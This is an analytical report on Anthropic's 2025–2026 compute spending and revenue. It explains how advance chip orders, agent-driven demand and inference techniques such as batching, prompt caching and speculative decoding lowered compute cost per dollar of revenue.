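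Gross margin is also a poor warning sign of a price war. Herrera and Kahn point to the risk that Anthropic will have to cut its token prices. If it had charged 20% less in the first half of 2026 and sold the same amount, it would have lost more than $3 billion of revenue, and its compute ratio would have risen from 55 cents to 69. Its gross margin would have fallen only from 85% to about 82%.

### OpenAI and ordinary software companies

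OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor, had $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs in 2025, or $2.60 in costs per dollar of revenue. These figures come from an audited statement that Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Close to half of the costs, and about 81% of cost of revenue, went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier.

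Those totals are not enough to calculate OpenAI's gross margin, because they do not show how much of its spending was cost of revenue, but they allow a rough comparison of scale. In 2025, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft came to somewhat less than $1.30 per dollar of revenue, while Anthropic's compute from all suppliers cost $1.60 per dollar of revenue. Some of the Microsoft payments may not have been for compute, and OpenAI has other suppliers, so the figures do not show which company used compute more efficiently. They do show that Anthropic's position in 2025 was very different from its position in 2026, so comparing its 85% with OpenAI's 2025 results would be unfair to OpenAI.

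Established software companies typically report gross margins of about 70% to 85%. Anthropic's reported margin is at the top of that range, which is surprising for a company that needs specialised chips to serve every request. However, mature software companies commonly spend about a fifth of their revenue on research and development, mostly on salaries. Anthropic spent about 60%, if the $9.7 billion is all of its research and development spending, and up to two-thirds of that was compute.

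## Why did revenue grow faster than the computing bill?

Much of Anthropic's computing bill for early 2026 came from capacity it had ordered before it knew how much it would sell. Demand far exceeded the plan, so the company earned more from chips it was already paying for. Its research computing also didn't have to grow as fast as sales, and each dollar it spent serving customers brought in more revenue than a year earlier.

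### How advance orders move the ratio

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that building and reserving a data centre takes a year or two, so the company has to decide early how much compute it will want. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one such decision. In November 2025, when Anthropic's run-rate revenue was below $9 billion, it announced a $50 billion plan for computing infrastructure in the United States. As part of that plan, it is leasing Google-designed chips for five years. The chips arrive in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, and lenders expect to have paid for about $24 billion worth by summer 2027.

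Once the capacity arrives, the company divides it between serving customers and research, and the split doesn't change the bill. Amodei said that a developer can aim for a certain split, but demand determines the actual one. Research gets fewer chips than the company intended when demand is strong, and more when it is weak. He concluded that "profitability happens when you underestimated the amount of demand you were going to get", and that losses come from overestimating it.

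He illustrated this with a simplified company that pays $100 billion a year for compute and uses half of it for serving, which supports $150 billion of revenue. The middle row of the table is his example. The other two rows are invented, based on his assumption that each dollar of serving compute supports $3 of revenue.

| Demand | Revenue | Compute for serving | Compute for research | Compute ratio | Left after compute |
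|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below plan | $90 billion | $30 billion | $70 billion | 111 cents | −$10 billion |
| As planned | $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | 67 cents | $50 billion |
| Above plan | $210 billion | $70 billion | $30 billion | 48 cents | $110 billion |

All three rows have the same chips, models, prices and 67% gross margin. Only the number of paying requests changes, yet the compute ratio is more than twice as high in the worst case as in the best. Revenue can grow this way only until every chip is serving customers. At that point revenue would reach $300 billion and the ratio would fall to 33 cents, but the company would have no compute left to develop its next model. To increase revenue further, it would have to raise prices or get more chips.

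The top row shows the danger for Anthropic. Kahn warns that the company's fixed commitments would squeeze margins if demand slowed. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes the filing, which describes revenue as mainly consumption-based, with much of it outside long-term contracts. Customers can therefore cut their use of Claude much faster than Anthropic can cut its leases.

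Amodei responded to this danger by ordering compute cautiously. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, and its run rate was about $10 billion at the start of 2026. Two more years at that pace would bring it to $1 trillion. But he said that if Anthropic bought $1 trillion of compute a year on that assumption and revenue reached only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Ordering too little would only lose it some sales. He said Anthropic had bought enough for fairly strong growth, but not enough for revenue to keep growing tenfold a year. So if growth stayed near its earlier pace, compute spending was likely to be low relative to revenue.

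His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that this meant Anthropic would be profitable because it systematically underinvested in compute. Amodei denied it and said that demand was hard to predict. Patel then asked why a company that believed in rapid AI progress wouldn't give research more than half of its compute and accept the losses. Amodei replied that research compute has diminishing returns. Raising its share from 50% to 70% would give researchers 1.4 times as much compute but improve the model only slightly, so the extra $20 billion might be better spent on serving customers or hiring engineers.

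If he is right, Anthropic loses little when it moves chips from research to serving customers for a few months, but it would lose those customers if it neglected new models for long.

### Did this happen in the first half of 2026?

Parekh's *AI: Anthropic's S-1* (2026) reports the compute ratio for the first quarter of 2025 and how much revenue and compute grew in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Combining these figures with the totals in the filing gives a six-quarter series.

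| Quarter | Revenue ($ billion) | Compute ($ billion) | Revenue growth on previous quarter | Compute growth on previous quarter | Cents per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | 0.38 | 0.94 | | | 251 |
| Second, 2025 | 0.79 | 1.39 | 109% | 47% | 176 |
| Third, 2025 | 1.38 | 2.05 | 76% | 47% | 148 |
| Fourth, 2025 | 2.04 | 2.96 | 48% | 44% | 145 |
| First, 2026 | 4.73 | 3.39 | 132% | 15% | 72 |
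| Second, 2026 | 11.56 | 5.56 | 144% | 64% | 48 |

The first quarter of 2026 fits Amodei's account well. Revenue more than doubled, while compute expense grew more slowly than in any other quarter of the series. If the usual lead time of 12 to 18 months applied, Anthropic ordered most of that quarter's capacity between the summer of 2024 and early 2025, when its run-rate revenue was only about $1 billion.

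Slow growth in compute spending also lowered the ratio. If the bill had risen by 45%, roughly its pace in 2025, the ratio would have been about 91 cents instead of 72. So faster revenue growth explains about three-quarters of the fall from 145 cents, and the unusually small increase in compute spending explains the rest. That increase may have been small only because of when new data centres happened to open.

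The second quarter fits this explanation less well, because compute expense grew by 64%, the fastest rise in the series. Anthropic was no longer relying only on old orders, since the discounted SpaceX capacity, for example, began to arrive in May. Compute expense per dollar of revenue still fell because revenue grew by 144%.

Revenue had also been outgrowing compute for years before the surge. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, that the bill rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Parekh puts 2023 revenue at $41 million, so Anthropic spent more than $10 on compute that year for each dollar it earned. By 2025, annual revenue had grown about 112-fold and the compute bill about 17-fold, which lowered compute spending to $1.60 per dollar of revenue.

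When revenue grows tenfold a year and compute fourfold, the ratio of compute to revenue falls by 60% a year, even without unexpected demand. But the decline had almost stopped by late 2025. In the fourth quarter, revenue grew by 48% and compute by 44%. The revenue surge in early 2026 brought the ratio down again.

### Planning for tenfold growth

At Anthropic's developer conference in May 2026, Amodei said that revenue and usage had grown in the first quarter at a pace equivalent to 80-fold a year. CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on company growth* quotes him as saying that Anthropic had planned for anything from slight to tenfold growth. He attributed the company's "difficulties with compute" to this gap. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it hit a $30 billion revenue run rate* reports the same comparison.

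The headline of *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) is wrong, although the article correctly describes the figure as an annualised rate. An 80-fold rise on the previous quarter would have meant revenue of $163 billion. Revenue that triples every quarter grows 81-fold in a year, so Amodei's figure amounts to a tripling in one quarter. This agrees with *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), which found that Anthropic's run rate more than tripled during the quarter. Recorded revenue grew only 2.3-fold because it counts sales from the whole quarter, including the slower early weeks.

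Tenfold annual growth means multiplying revenue by about 1.78 each quarter. At that pace, Anthropic's run rate would have risen from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $16 billion by the end of March and about $28 billion by the end of June. Anthropic announced a run rate of $30 billion on 6 April, so it passed the top of its planned range for the end of June almost three months early.

The same path gives a rough estimate of what the surprise was worth.

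| | First quarter 2026 | Second quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue at a tenfold annual pace | about $3.0 billion | about $5.4 billion |
| Actual revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Actual compute ÷ revenue at the tenfold pace | about 111 cents | about 103 cents |
| Actual compute ratio | 72 cents | 48 cents |

On these numbers, Anthropic would have spent more on compute than it earned, even with growth at the top of the planned range. The second-quarter estimate exaggerates the effect, because Anthropic would presumably have rented less extra capacity if demand had been weaker. The first-quarter gap of about 39 cents is the better measure, because Anthropic had less time to adjust then. Anthropic also probably expected less than tenfold growth. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the February interview, notes Amodei's guess that tenfold growth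 would start to level off during 2026.

### Where the demand came from

Much of the new demand came from agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, reads a company's code, edits files, runs tests and corrects its own mistakes. Each step sends more tokens through the model. Sacra points out that a customer's spending can therefore grow as it delegates more and longer tasks, even if it adds no users.

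Futurum reports that Claude Code reached $1 billion of annualised revenue within six months of its public launch and later passed $2.5 billion. The later figure probably predates most of the surge that took Anthropic's total run rate to $47 billion in May, so it is a poor guide to Claude Code's share of the new revenue. Parekh credits the company's growth to Claude Code and Cowork, which lets people delegate other kinds of office work. The Chinese journalist 龙玥 (Long Yue), summarising reporting by The Information in *IPO前的军备竞赛*, says the same two products caused Anthropic's rush to sign computing deals.

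The number of large customers also grew at the same time. Customers spending at an annual rate of more than $1 million rose from 500 in February to over 1,000 by early April, according to Futurum. Tully reports that Anthropic had 950 customers worth more than $100,000 a year in September 2025. By August 2026 Anthropic had told investors that it had 6,000, according to a Financial Times story summarised by Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI. The filing's figure of 11,900 is for the end of September.

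Existing customers also spent roughly nine times as much as a year earlier, according to Sacra, which puts net revenue retention at about 900%. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times its level a year before. If the retention figure covers all customers, about 70% of revenue came from customers it already had a year earlier. This is consistent with companies trying an agent on a few tasks before using it throughout their business.

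### Rationing when chips ran short

Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the surge strained Anthropic's infrastructure. To cope, the company rented a data centre from Elon Musk's SpaceX and limited how much subscribers could use Claude at peak hours.

Such limits can lower the compute ratio. If subscribers move some tasks from the afternoon to the evening, the same chips can complete more work in a day.

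Limits on subscribers also free capacity for customers who pay by the token. Suppose a group of chips costs $40 a day and can handle 100 units of work (all the numbers are invented). Subscribers use 40 units and pay $20 a day in flat fees, and other customers buy the remaining 60 units at $1 each. Revenue is $80 and the compute ratio is 50 cents. If the company limits subscribers to 30 units and sells the other 10, revenue rises to $90 and the ratio falls to 44 cents.

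The gain lasts only if subscribers stay. A programmer who reaches their usage limit in the middle of a working day can switch to a competitor, and a company that turns away too much work loses some of the demand that made its chips so productive. Renting more capacity raised Anthropic's compute bill but reduced this risk.

Anthropic also expanded its longer-term plans. In December 2025 it told investors it would spend $180 billion on renting servers by 2029, according to Long Yue. By September 2026 its announced agreements could cost up to $517 billion over about a decade. The increase is only a rough measure of how much the surge surprised Anthropic, because the two figures cover different periods and it had signed some of the agreements before the surge.

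### Did training become cheaper?

Anthropic's training spending fell as a share of revenue, but the total almost certainly rose. There is much less evidence on how the cost of training a model to a fixed level of ability changed.

| Meaning of "cheaper" | First half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of reaching a given capability | Probably fell, amount unknown | Anthropic's own statements |
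| Total research compute | Rose from about $1.3 billion to $6.5 billion | Calculated from the filing |
| Research compute per dollar of revenue | Fell from about 112 cents to 40 | Calculated from the filing |

Research compute here means all compute outside cost of revenue.

Anthropic says it has found ways to train and run its models more efficiently, as Fortune reported in a profile of Amodei. This is plausible, because better training methods let a developer reach the same result with less compute. But developers usually aim for a better model, and spending the savings on a larger one can leave the bill the same or higher. The totals in the filing combine every model and experiment, so they are not enough to confirm or refute Anthropic's claim.

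The figures rule out a fall in total spending under any ordinary split of the bill between research and serving. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, described the upfront cost of training as "really big" in June 2026, according to Research & Development World. You's estimate that Anthropic's spending grows fourfold a year covers both research and serving, and research made up most of the bill in the first half of 2026.

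Compute cost per dollar of revenue could fall because a developer trains a model once and can then sell it to any number of customers. Each additional request requires more serving compute but no more training. If Anthropic's spending on research compute had grown fourteenfold along with revenue, it would have been about $18 billion in the first half of 2026 instead of $6.5 billion.

In the February interview, Dario Amodei gave the example of a model that costs $1 billion to train. The next year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to serve, so the model earns $2 billion over its life. That same year, the company spends $10 billion training a successor and loses $7 billion overall. The company therefore spends 275 cents on compute per dollar of revenue that year, not far from Anthropic's actual 251 cents in early 2025.

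To continue his example with invented numbers, suppose the successor brings in $40 billion and costs $10 billion to serve. If the company again spends ten times as much on training as the year before, or $100 billion, the ratio stays at 275 cents. If it spends only four times as much, or $40 billion, the ratio falls to 125 cents, because training now costs 100 cents per dollar of revenue instead of 250.

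### Was research squeezed?

Amodei's account implies that the surge should have taken compute away from researchers, but Anthropic's quarterly totals suggest that it slowed the growth of research compute for one quarter.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's cost of revenue averaged 15 cents per dollar of revenue. At that rate, the $2.69 billion of revenue it added in the first quarter required about $0.4 billion of additional serving compute. Its total compute bill rose by $0.43 billion, which left almost nothing for more research. In the second quarter, the added revenue required about $1.0 billion of additional serving compute, but the bill rose by $2.17 billion, which left about $1.2 billion for more research.

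These amounts are rough because serving may have cost more than 15 cents per dollar of revenue in the earlier months. Research compute could have grown somewhat in the first quarter or shrunk, but it cannot have grown by more than $0.43 billion unless serving costs fell while revenue more than doubled.

Over the full year, serving's share of Anthropic's compute moved in the opposite direction from Amodei's example, falling from about 44% in the first half of 2025 to at most 27% a year later, even as demand surged. The share could fall because revenue per dollar of serving cost rose about sixfold. At the year-earlier rate, Anthropic would have needed $14.3 billion of serving compute to earn its revenue in the first half of 2026, more than its entire compute bill of $8.9 billion. Advance orders explain why the bill didn't keep up with demand, but not how Anthropic met that demand with so few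 chips.

### Prices and product mix up to June

Revenue may have grown faster partly because customers moved to more expensive models. Haiku and Sonnet are Anthropic's cheaper models, Opus is more expensive and Fable is the most expensive. Moving to a more expensive model lowers compute cost per dollar of revenue only if the price rises by a larger percentage than the compute cost. Suppose Anthropic charges $10 for a batch of tokens from a small model and spends $3 on compute to produce it, or 30 cents per dollar of revenue. If it charges $20 for the same batch from a larger model, the ratio falls to 20 cents if compute costs $4, stays at 30 cents if it costs $6 and rises to 40 cents if it costs $8.

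Spending data show that customers favoured Opus, a more expensive line. Willison reproduces estimates that Ramp, a payment card company, made from the billing data of 70,000 businesses. In July 2026, all versions of Opus together accounted for about 41% of these businesses' spending on Anthropic's models, Sonnet for 13%, Fable for 8% and Haiku for 1%. These models cover only 63% of the spending, and data from one month just after the half-year ended can't show how the mix had changed. The figures do suggest, as Willison also concluded, that customers were willing to pay for Opus but that many found Fable too expensive.

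Opus also seems to be profitable to serve. SemiAnalysis, which had put Anthropic's overall inference margin above 70%, later estimated more than 85% for Opus 4.8, according to Research & Development World. At a 70% margin, each dollar spent on serving compute brings in about $3.33 of revenue, compared with about $6.67 at 85%. These are outside estimates from different dates, so some of the difference may reflect falling costs rather than a better mix of models. Still, they give no sign that the cost of running Opus cancelled out its higher price.

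Billing also affects compute cost per dollar of revenue. Consumption-based sales made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and subscriptions the other 21%, according to Sacra. Suppose a subscriber pays $200 a month and uses $50 of compute, or 25 cents per dollar of revenue. If an agent triples the subscriber's usage, the compute costs $150 and the ratio rises to 75 cents. When a customer who pays by the token triples its usage, its bill also triples, so a 25-cent ratio would stay the same.

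Agents make this difference larger because they let one person use far more tokens. Anthropic's company plans charge a fee for each user and bill model usage separately, so heavy use produces revenue as well as costs. But this also gives customers a reason to economise. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* warns that Claude Code can become expensive quickly, and some organisations have already reduced their use because of the cost.

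Prices and mix probably contributed little to the first-quarter surge in revenue. Amodei said that revenue and usage had both grown at an 80-fold annual pace. If the two grew equally fast, the average price per unit of usage hardly changed, and nearly all of the additional revenue came from volume. But his remark was informal, and he did not say how Anthropic measures usage.

They could have mattered more over the whole year, but they are unlikely to explain most of the sixfold rise in revenue per dollar of serving cost. On the price list that Sacra gives for November, after Anthropic had cut some prices, Opus 5.5 costs twice as much per token as Sonnet 5.5. If the gap was similar in June, moving every customer from Sonnet to Opus would have doubled revenue per token. Revenue per dollar of compute would have doubled only if Opus needed no more compute than Sonnet. Even then, fuller use of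 chips and cheaper token production would have to account for a further threefold improvement.

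## How did it become cheaper to serve each token?

Newer chips produce more tokens per dollar, and better software gets more paid work out of each chip. Anthropic has confirmed that it moves work between several kinds of chips to keep costs down and that it stores processed prompts for reuse. The best measurements of the savings from such methods come from other companies' models, so they are only a guide to what Anthropic may have saved on Claude.

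### The cost of a token

The cost of serving depends on what a chip costs, how fast it works and how much of the time it has work to do:

cost per token = hourly cost of a chip ÷ (tokens per hour when busy × share of time busy)

Suppose a chip costs $3.60 an hour, produces 1,000 tokens a second when busy, and is busy half the time. It produces 1.8 million tokens in an average hour, at a cost of $2.00 per million. All the numbers for this chip in this section are invented. The table changes one factor at a time.

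| Change | Hourly cost | Tokens per second when busy | Share of time busy | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $3.60 | 1,000 | 50% | $2.00 |
| Cheaper chip | $2.70 | 1,000 | 50% | $1.50 |
| Faster output | $3.60 | 2,000 | 50% | $1.00 |
| Less idle time | $3.60 | 1,000 | 75% | $1.33 |
| All three | $2.70 | 2,000 | 75% | $0.50 |

The savings multiply, so three moderate improvements together cut the cost of serving each token to a quarter of what it was. If the price stays at $10 per million tokens, the cost of serving falls from 20 cents per dollar of revenue to 5 cents.

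Part of the drop in cost per token required no new engineering, because the surge in demand in early 2026 would have filled idle hours on chips Anthropic was already paying for. Most of the techniques below increase the number of tokens a busy chip produces, which is the other part of the formula.

### Reading a prompt and generating a reply

A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers it learned in training. To process a token, a chip has to fetch the weights from its memory and then do arithmetic with them. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data the memory can deliver per second.

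When a model reads a prompt, it has all of the text in advance, so the chip can fetch the weights once and apply them to thousands of tokens together. When the model writes a reply, each new token depends on the one before it, so the chip has to fetch the weights again for every token. This is why arithmetic tends to be the bottleneck in reading and memory bandwidth in writing, as *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) explains. The article introduces a test by the research firm SemiAnalysis that replays recorded coding-agent sessions on different chips.

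Suppose the example chip can fetch 5,000 gigabytes a second and runs a model with 50 billion weights of one byte each. Fetching them all takes 10 milliseconds. Each weight needs about two operations per token, so if the chip can do 2,500 trillion operations a second, the arithmetic for one token takes about 0.04 milliseconds. When the chip writes a reply for a single user, it produces 100 tokens a second and its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. It can read a prompt at up to 25,000 tokens a second.

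The two jobs strain different parts of a chip, so some operators run them on separate groups of chips. Nvidia's most competitive setups for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large Chinese model, do this, according to Quilici and colleagues.

### Batching many requests

Once the chip has fetched the weights, it can also use them for other users' replies. With ten replies in progress, it produces ten tokens in almost the same 10 milliseconds, or 1,000 a second, which is the speed assumed at the start.

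But each conversation needs its own KV cache, which stores the intermediate results the model computes for each token it reads. The model needs these results again for every token it writes. Suppose the cache for a long conversation takes up 5 gigabytes and the chip has 160 gigabytes of memory, of which the weights occupy 50.

| Replies in progress | Short conversations: tokens per second | Cost per million tokens | Long conversations: tokens per second | Cost per million tokens |
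|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $20.00 | 91 | $22.00 |
| 10 | 1,000 | $2.00 | 500 | $4.00 |
| 20 | 2,000 | $1.00 | 667 | $3.00 |
| 100 | 10,000 | $0.20 | Too large for memory | |

The table treats the cache of a short conversation as negligible. Going from ten replies to twenty halves the cost of short conversations but cuts the cost of long ones by only a quarter, because the chip then spends most of its time fetching their caches.

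Quilici and colleagues measured how much memory matters by running DeepSeek V4 Pro on eight-chip setups of Nvidia's B200 and its successor, the B300, which has 50% more memory. The model's weights take up the same space on both, so nearly all of the extra memory was free for conversations. The B300 setup had room for about 43 million tokens of context and the B200 setup for 22 million. With 384 sessions running at once, the B300 chips still had 91% of the context they needed in their own memory. The B200 chips had only 73% with 196 sessions, and had to load most of the rest from slower memory.

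Scheduling also affects the cost of each token. In another test on the same model, new prompts kept interrupting the replies in progress. Making the chips generate some tokens between prompts raised output by 141%, but the median wait for the first token rose from 36.5 seconds to 59. Few people would accept that wait in a live conversation, although an agent working overnight could. A provider can often make tokens cheaper by making users wait longer, so a cost per token means little without the response time.

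### Reusing a processed prompt

A coding agent sends its whole conversation back to the model at every step, with the newest file or test result added at the end. SemiAnalysis recorded 393 Claude Code sessions among its own staff and released them for the test. The median request in those sessions contained 142,000 tokens, and the median reply contained 444.

Prompt caching keeps the intermediate results from the previous step, so the model reads only what is new instead of all 142,000 tokens each time. On the example chip, reading the full prompt would take about 5.7 seconds and writing the reply about 0.9, assuming ten long conversations at once. If 95% of the prompt is cached, reading takes about 0.3 seconds. The request then needs 1.2 seconds of chip time instead of 6.6, and its cost falls from about 1.3 cents to 0.2 cents.

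The actual saving is smaller because loading stored results also takes time, especially when the chip's own memory is full and the provider has moved them to cheaper memory elsewhere in the server. But in one measurement that Quilici and colleagues report, reloading 32,000 tokens from ordinary server memory took about 0.32 seconds, compared with roughly 2.5 seconds to process them again. In another, on DeepSeek V4, keeping results in server memory raised output by 82% over recomputing whatever no longer fitted on the chips.

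A 95% hit rate is realistic, but only with well-tuned software. One program for AMD chips found nine out of ten matching prompts but discarded them because a small part of the stored results was missing. After AMD's engineers fixed this, the program reused 96% of tokens on the same recorded sessions, up from 5.6%.

A provider also has to send each request to the chips that hold its cache. When four chips running the model MiniMax M3 each kept a separate cache, many conversations came back to the wrong chip, so the system reused 29% of the tokens when it could have reused 96%. Anthropic has said that it keeps a session on the same servers to avoid this problem.

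Anthropic keeps a stored prompt for five minutes by default, which is long enough for most agent work. In the recorded sessions, the median pause between steps was under four seconds, and only about a tenth of pauses lasted more than a minute.

Caching probably helps Anthropic more than it helps a provider whose customers mostly ask single questions, because much of Anthropic's growth came from Claude Code. But Anthropic passes part of the benefit on to customers by charging less for cached tokens than for new ones.

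### Using fewer weights and smaller numbers

Many recent models are mixture-of-experts models, which divide most of their weights into groups, called experts, and use only a few experts for each token. DeepSeek V4 Pro has about 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion, or 3%, for each token. That cuts the arithmetic by a factor of about 33 compared with using them all.

The saving in memory is much smaller. The chips still have to store every expert, and different users' tokens use different ones, so a large batch may require nearly all of them. Providers therefore spread the experts over many chips. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek R1, an older model with 256 experts. With eight chips, each holds 32 experts; with 64, each holds only four. Each chip then fetches fewer weights and uses them for more tokens at a time.

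Spreading a model out can also reduce its output. In the MiniMax M3 test, the setup with separate caches also spread the experts over its four chips and produced 40% fewer tokens than a simpler setup. Most of the loss probably came from the caches, but a provider can't always spread the experts without also separating the caches.

Providers can also store each weight with less precision. Using half a byte per weight instead of a full byte would let the example chip fetch its weights in 5 milliseconds. The cost per million tokens would fall from $2.00 to $1.00 with ten short conversations, but only from $4.00 to $3.00 with ten long ones, because the caches would stay the same size.

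Quilici and colleagues found that Nvidia's B300, using 4-bit numbers, delivered 12 times as much performance per dollar as the older H100 on the model Qwen3.5. Halving the size of the numbers can roughly double the speed and leaves room for larger batches, so much of the gain must have come from the newer chip and its software.

Lower precision can make a model's answers worse, and small mistakes in handling the numbers are easy to miss. On one type of AMD chip, for example, software read one-byte numbers in the wrong format, which altered the model's stored context in a way that a speed test wouldn't have caught.

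### Drafting several tokens at once

A model can check several proposed tokens in one pass, much as it processes a prompt. In speculative decoding, a small, fast predictor drafts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them together. The main model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects and replaces that token with its own. If it produces three tokens per pass on average, it fetches its weights only a third as often.

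The predictor can be a separate model or an extra part of the main one. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* reports that in a benchmark of the second type on Nvidia's GB300 system, the cost per million tokens fell from about $2.35 to $0.11, a factor of 21.

The saving is probably that large because the comparison holds the speed for each user constant. A few extra tokens per pass couldn't produce it alone. If users need about 90 tokens a second, the example chip can handle only one long conversation without drafting, and a million tokens cost $22. With three tokens per pass, it can handle 20 conversations at 100 tokens a second each. The cost drops to $1, mostly because drafting allows a larger batch. A provider whose users tolerated slower replies could already have used large batches, so drafting would save it far less.

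The gain also depends on how predictable the text is. SemiAnalysis replaced its employees' private text with synthetic text before replaying the sessions, and a predictor might be unusually accurate or inaccurate on synthetic text. Quilici and colleagues therefore worked with software developers on a way to set the number of accepted tokens in advance. Benchmark results of this kind partly depend on that preset number.

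### Sending easy work to smaller models

Smaller models need less memory and arithmetic. If a small model costs a fifth as much to run and handles half of the tokens, the average cost per token falls by 40%. Coding agents generate plenty of easy work that a small model could handle, such as Claude Code's separate requests for session titles and summaries.

Whether this lowers Anthropic's compute cost per dollar of revenue depends on who gets the saving. A subscriber pays the same fee whichever model does the work, so Anthropic keeps the whole saving. A customer who pays by the token and switches from Opus to Sonnet pays half as much, so the ratio improves only if Sonnet costs less than half as much to run as Opus.

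### Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia chips

Anthropic runs Claude on several kinds of chips. In a 2025 report on technical problems that had degraded Claude's answers, it listed Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs (quoted in InfoQ, 2025). The 2026 filing adds AMD's chips. According to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, the filing describes a "proprietary orchestration layer" that decides which work runs on which chips. Anthropic says the layer took years to build, helps keep costs down and makes the company less dependent on any one supplier.

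Invest Like the Best's *Krishna Rao* (2026), a May podcast interview with Anthropic's finance chief, mentions daily meetings at which the company divides its compute between developing models, internal use and serving customers. *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a summary of the interview, adds that Anthropic writes its own compilers, the programs that turn a model's operations into instructions for a particular chip. It also works with Amazon's chip designers on future versions of Trainium.

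In the formula, being able to move work raises the share of time chips are busy, because customers' requests can use capacity that researchers don't need at the moment. It also lets Anthropic run each job on the chip that does it most cheaply. SemiAnalysis thought Trainium's main advantage was being the cheapest chip for some jobs. In *Amazon's AI Resurgence*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues (2025) rated it best on total cost per unit of memory bandwidth, which providers need most when generating replies.

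Supporting several types of chip adds engineering costs. Each type needs its own optimisations, and Anthropic says it holds all of them to strict standards so that Claude behaves the same everywhere. During the problems of 2025, a fault in the compiler for Google's chips affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. The engineers who prevent and fix such faults are counted under salaries, not compute, so the compute ratio understates the cost of these savings.

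Published comparisons suggest that the choice of chip makes a large difference:

- NVIDIA puts the cost per token on its GB300 system at up to 10 times less than on the older H200. This is a seller's best case.
- When Amazon introduced Trainium3 in December 2025, it promised more than four times the computing power of the previous generation and nearly four times the memory bandwidth, according to Fortune (2025). Those figures say nothing about the price.
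- In November 2026, Chen, Shan and Gao (2026), in *AWS Challenger*, found that Trainium3 beat every other chip except Nvidia's newest, Vera Rubin, on performance per dollar in replayed coding sessions. Google's TPUs also matched or beat the GB300 on the cost of generating tokens.

The last comparison is the most relevant to Anthropic, because the workload resembles Claude Code. But Chen and colleagues ran openly available models, and Amazon's chip designers helped them validate their experiments. They also calculated the cost of owning and operating the chips, whereas Anthropic rents most of its capacity. Its costs therefore depend on its contracts and on how much of their cost advantage the suppliers pass on.

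Trainium3 can't explain much of the improvement in early 2026. When Anthropic expanded its agreement with Amazon, it said that large amounts of Trainium2 capacity would arrive in the second quarter and Trainium3 at scale only later in the year. *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026) reports that Anthropic was serving customers on both chips by October.

They add that Anthropic also uses Trainium for part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from how well it did. Those attempts consist of generated tokens, so cheaper generation also lowers the cost of research. The savings could be large, because research takes up most of the computing bill, as *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) also reports.

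### How much of this is confirmed for Claude?

| Source of savings | What Anthropic has disclosed | What outsiders have to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Moving work between chips | It does this, and says it keeps costs down | The size of the saving |
| Prompt caching | It offers this, with a default lifetime of five minutes | How often it finds a stored prompt, and what that saves |
| Smaller models | It sells several sizes of Claude | How much work it moves to smaller ones by itself |
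| Batching, lower precision and drafting | | That it uses them, as large providers commonly do |
| Using only part of the weights | | That Claude works this way |

Anthropic almost certainly batches requests from different users, because serving one user at a time would be absurdly expensive. Claims about the design of its models are more speculative. Quilici and colleagues use Kimi K3, an openly available model with 2.8 trillion weights, as a stand-in for Anthropic's largest models, which they believe, as outsiders, are of similar size.

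Anthropic's revenue per dollar of serving cost rose about sixfold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Cheaper serving could plausibly account for most of that increase. If chips became twice as productive per dollar, better software raised their output by another 50%, and the share of time they were in use doubled, the cost per token would fall to a sixth of its earlier level.

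But only changes during that year can explain the improvement. Anthropic was already using three kinds of chips in the summer of 2025, so having them can't explain it, although using them better might. Caching could have helped even without technical progress, because agents that resend long prompts made up a larger share of the work.

### Falling prices across the industry

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents per question to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science with OpenAI's o3-mini. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents per question.

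The rate of decline depends on the task and the method. Roodman and Bye found declines of 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year, and cites earlier work in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and about 3-fold on another. None of these figures measures how fast Anthropic's own costs fell.

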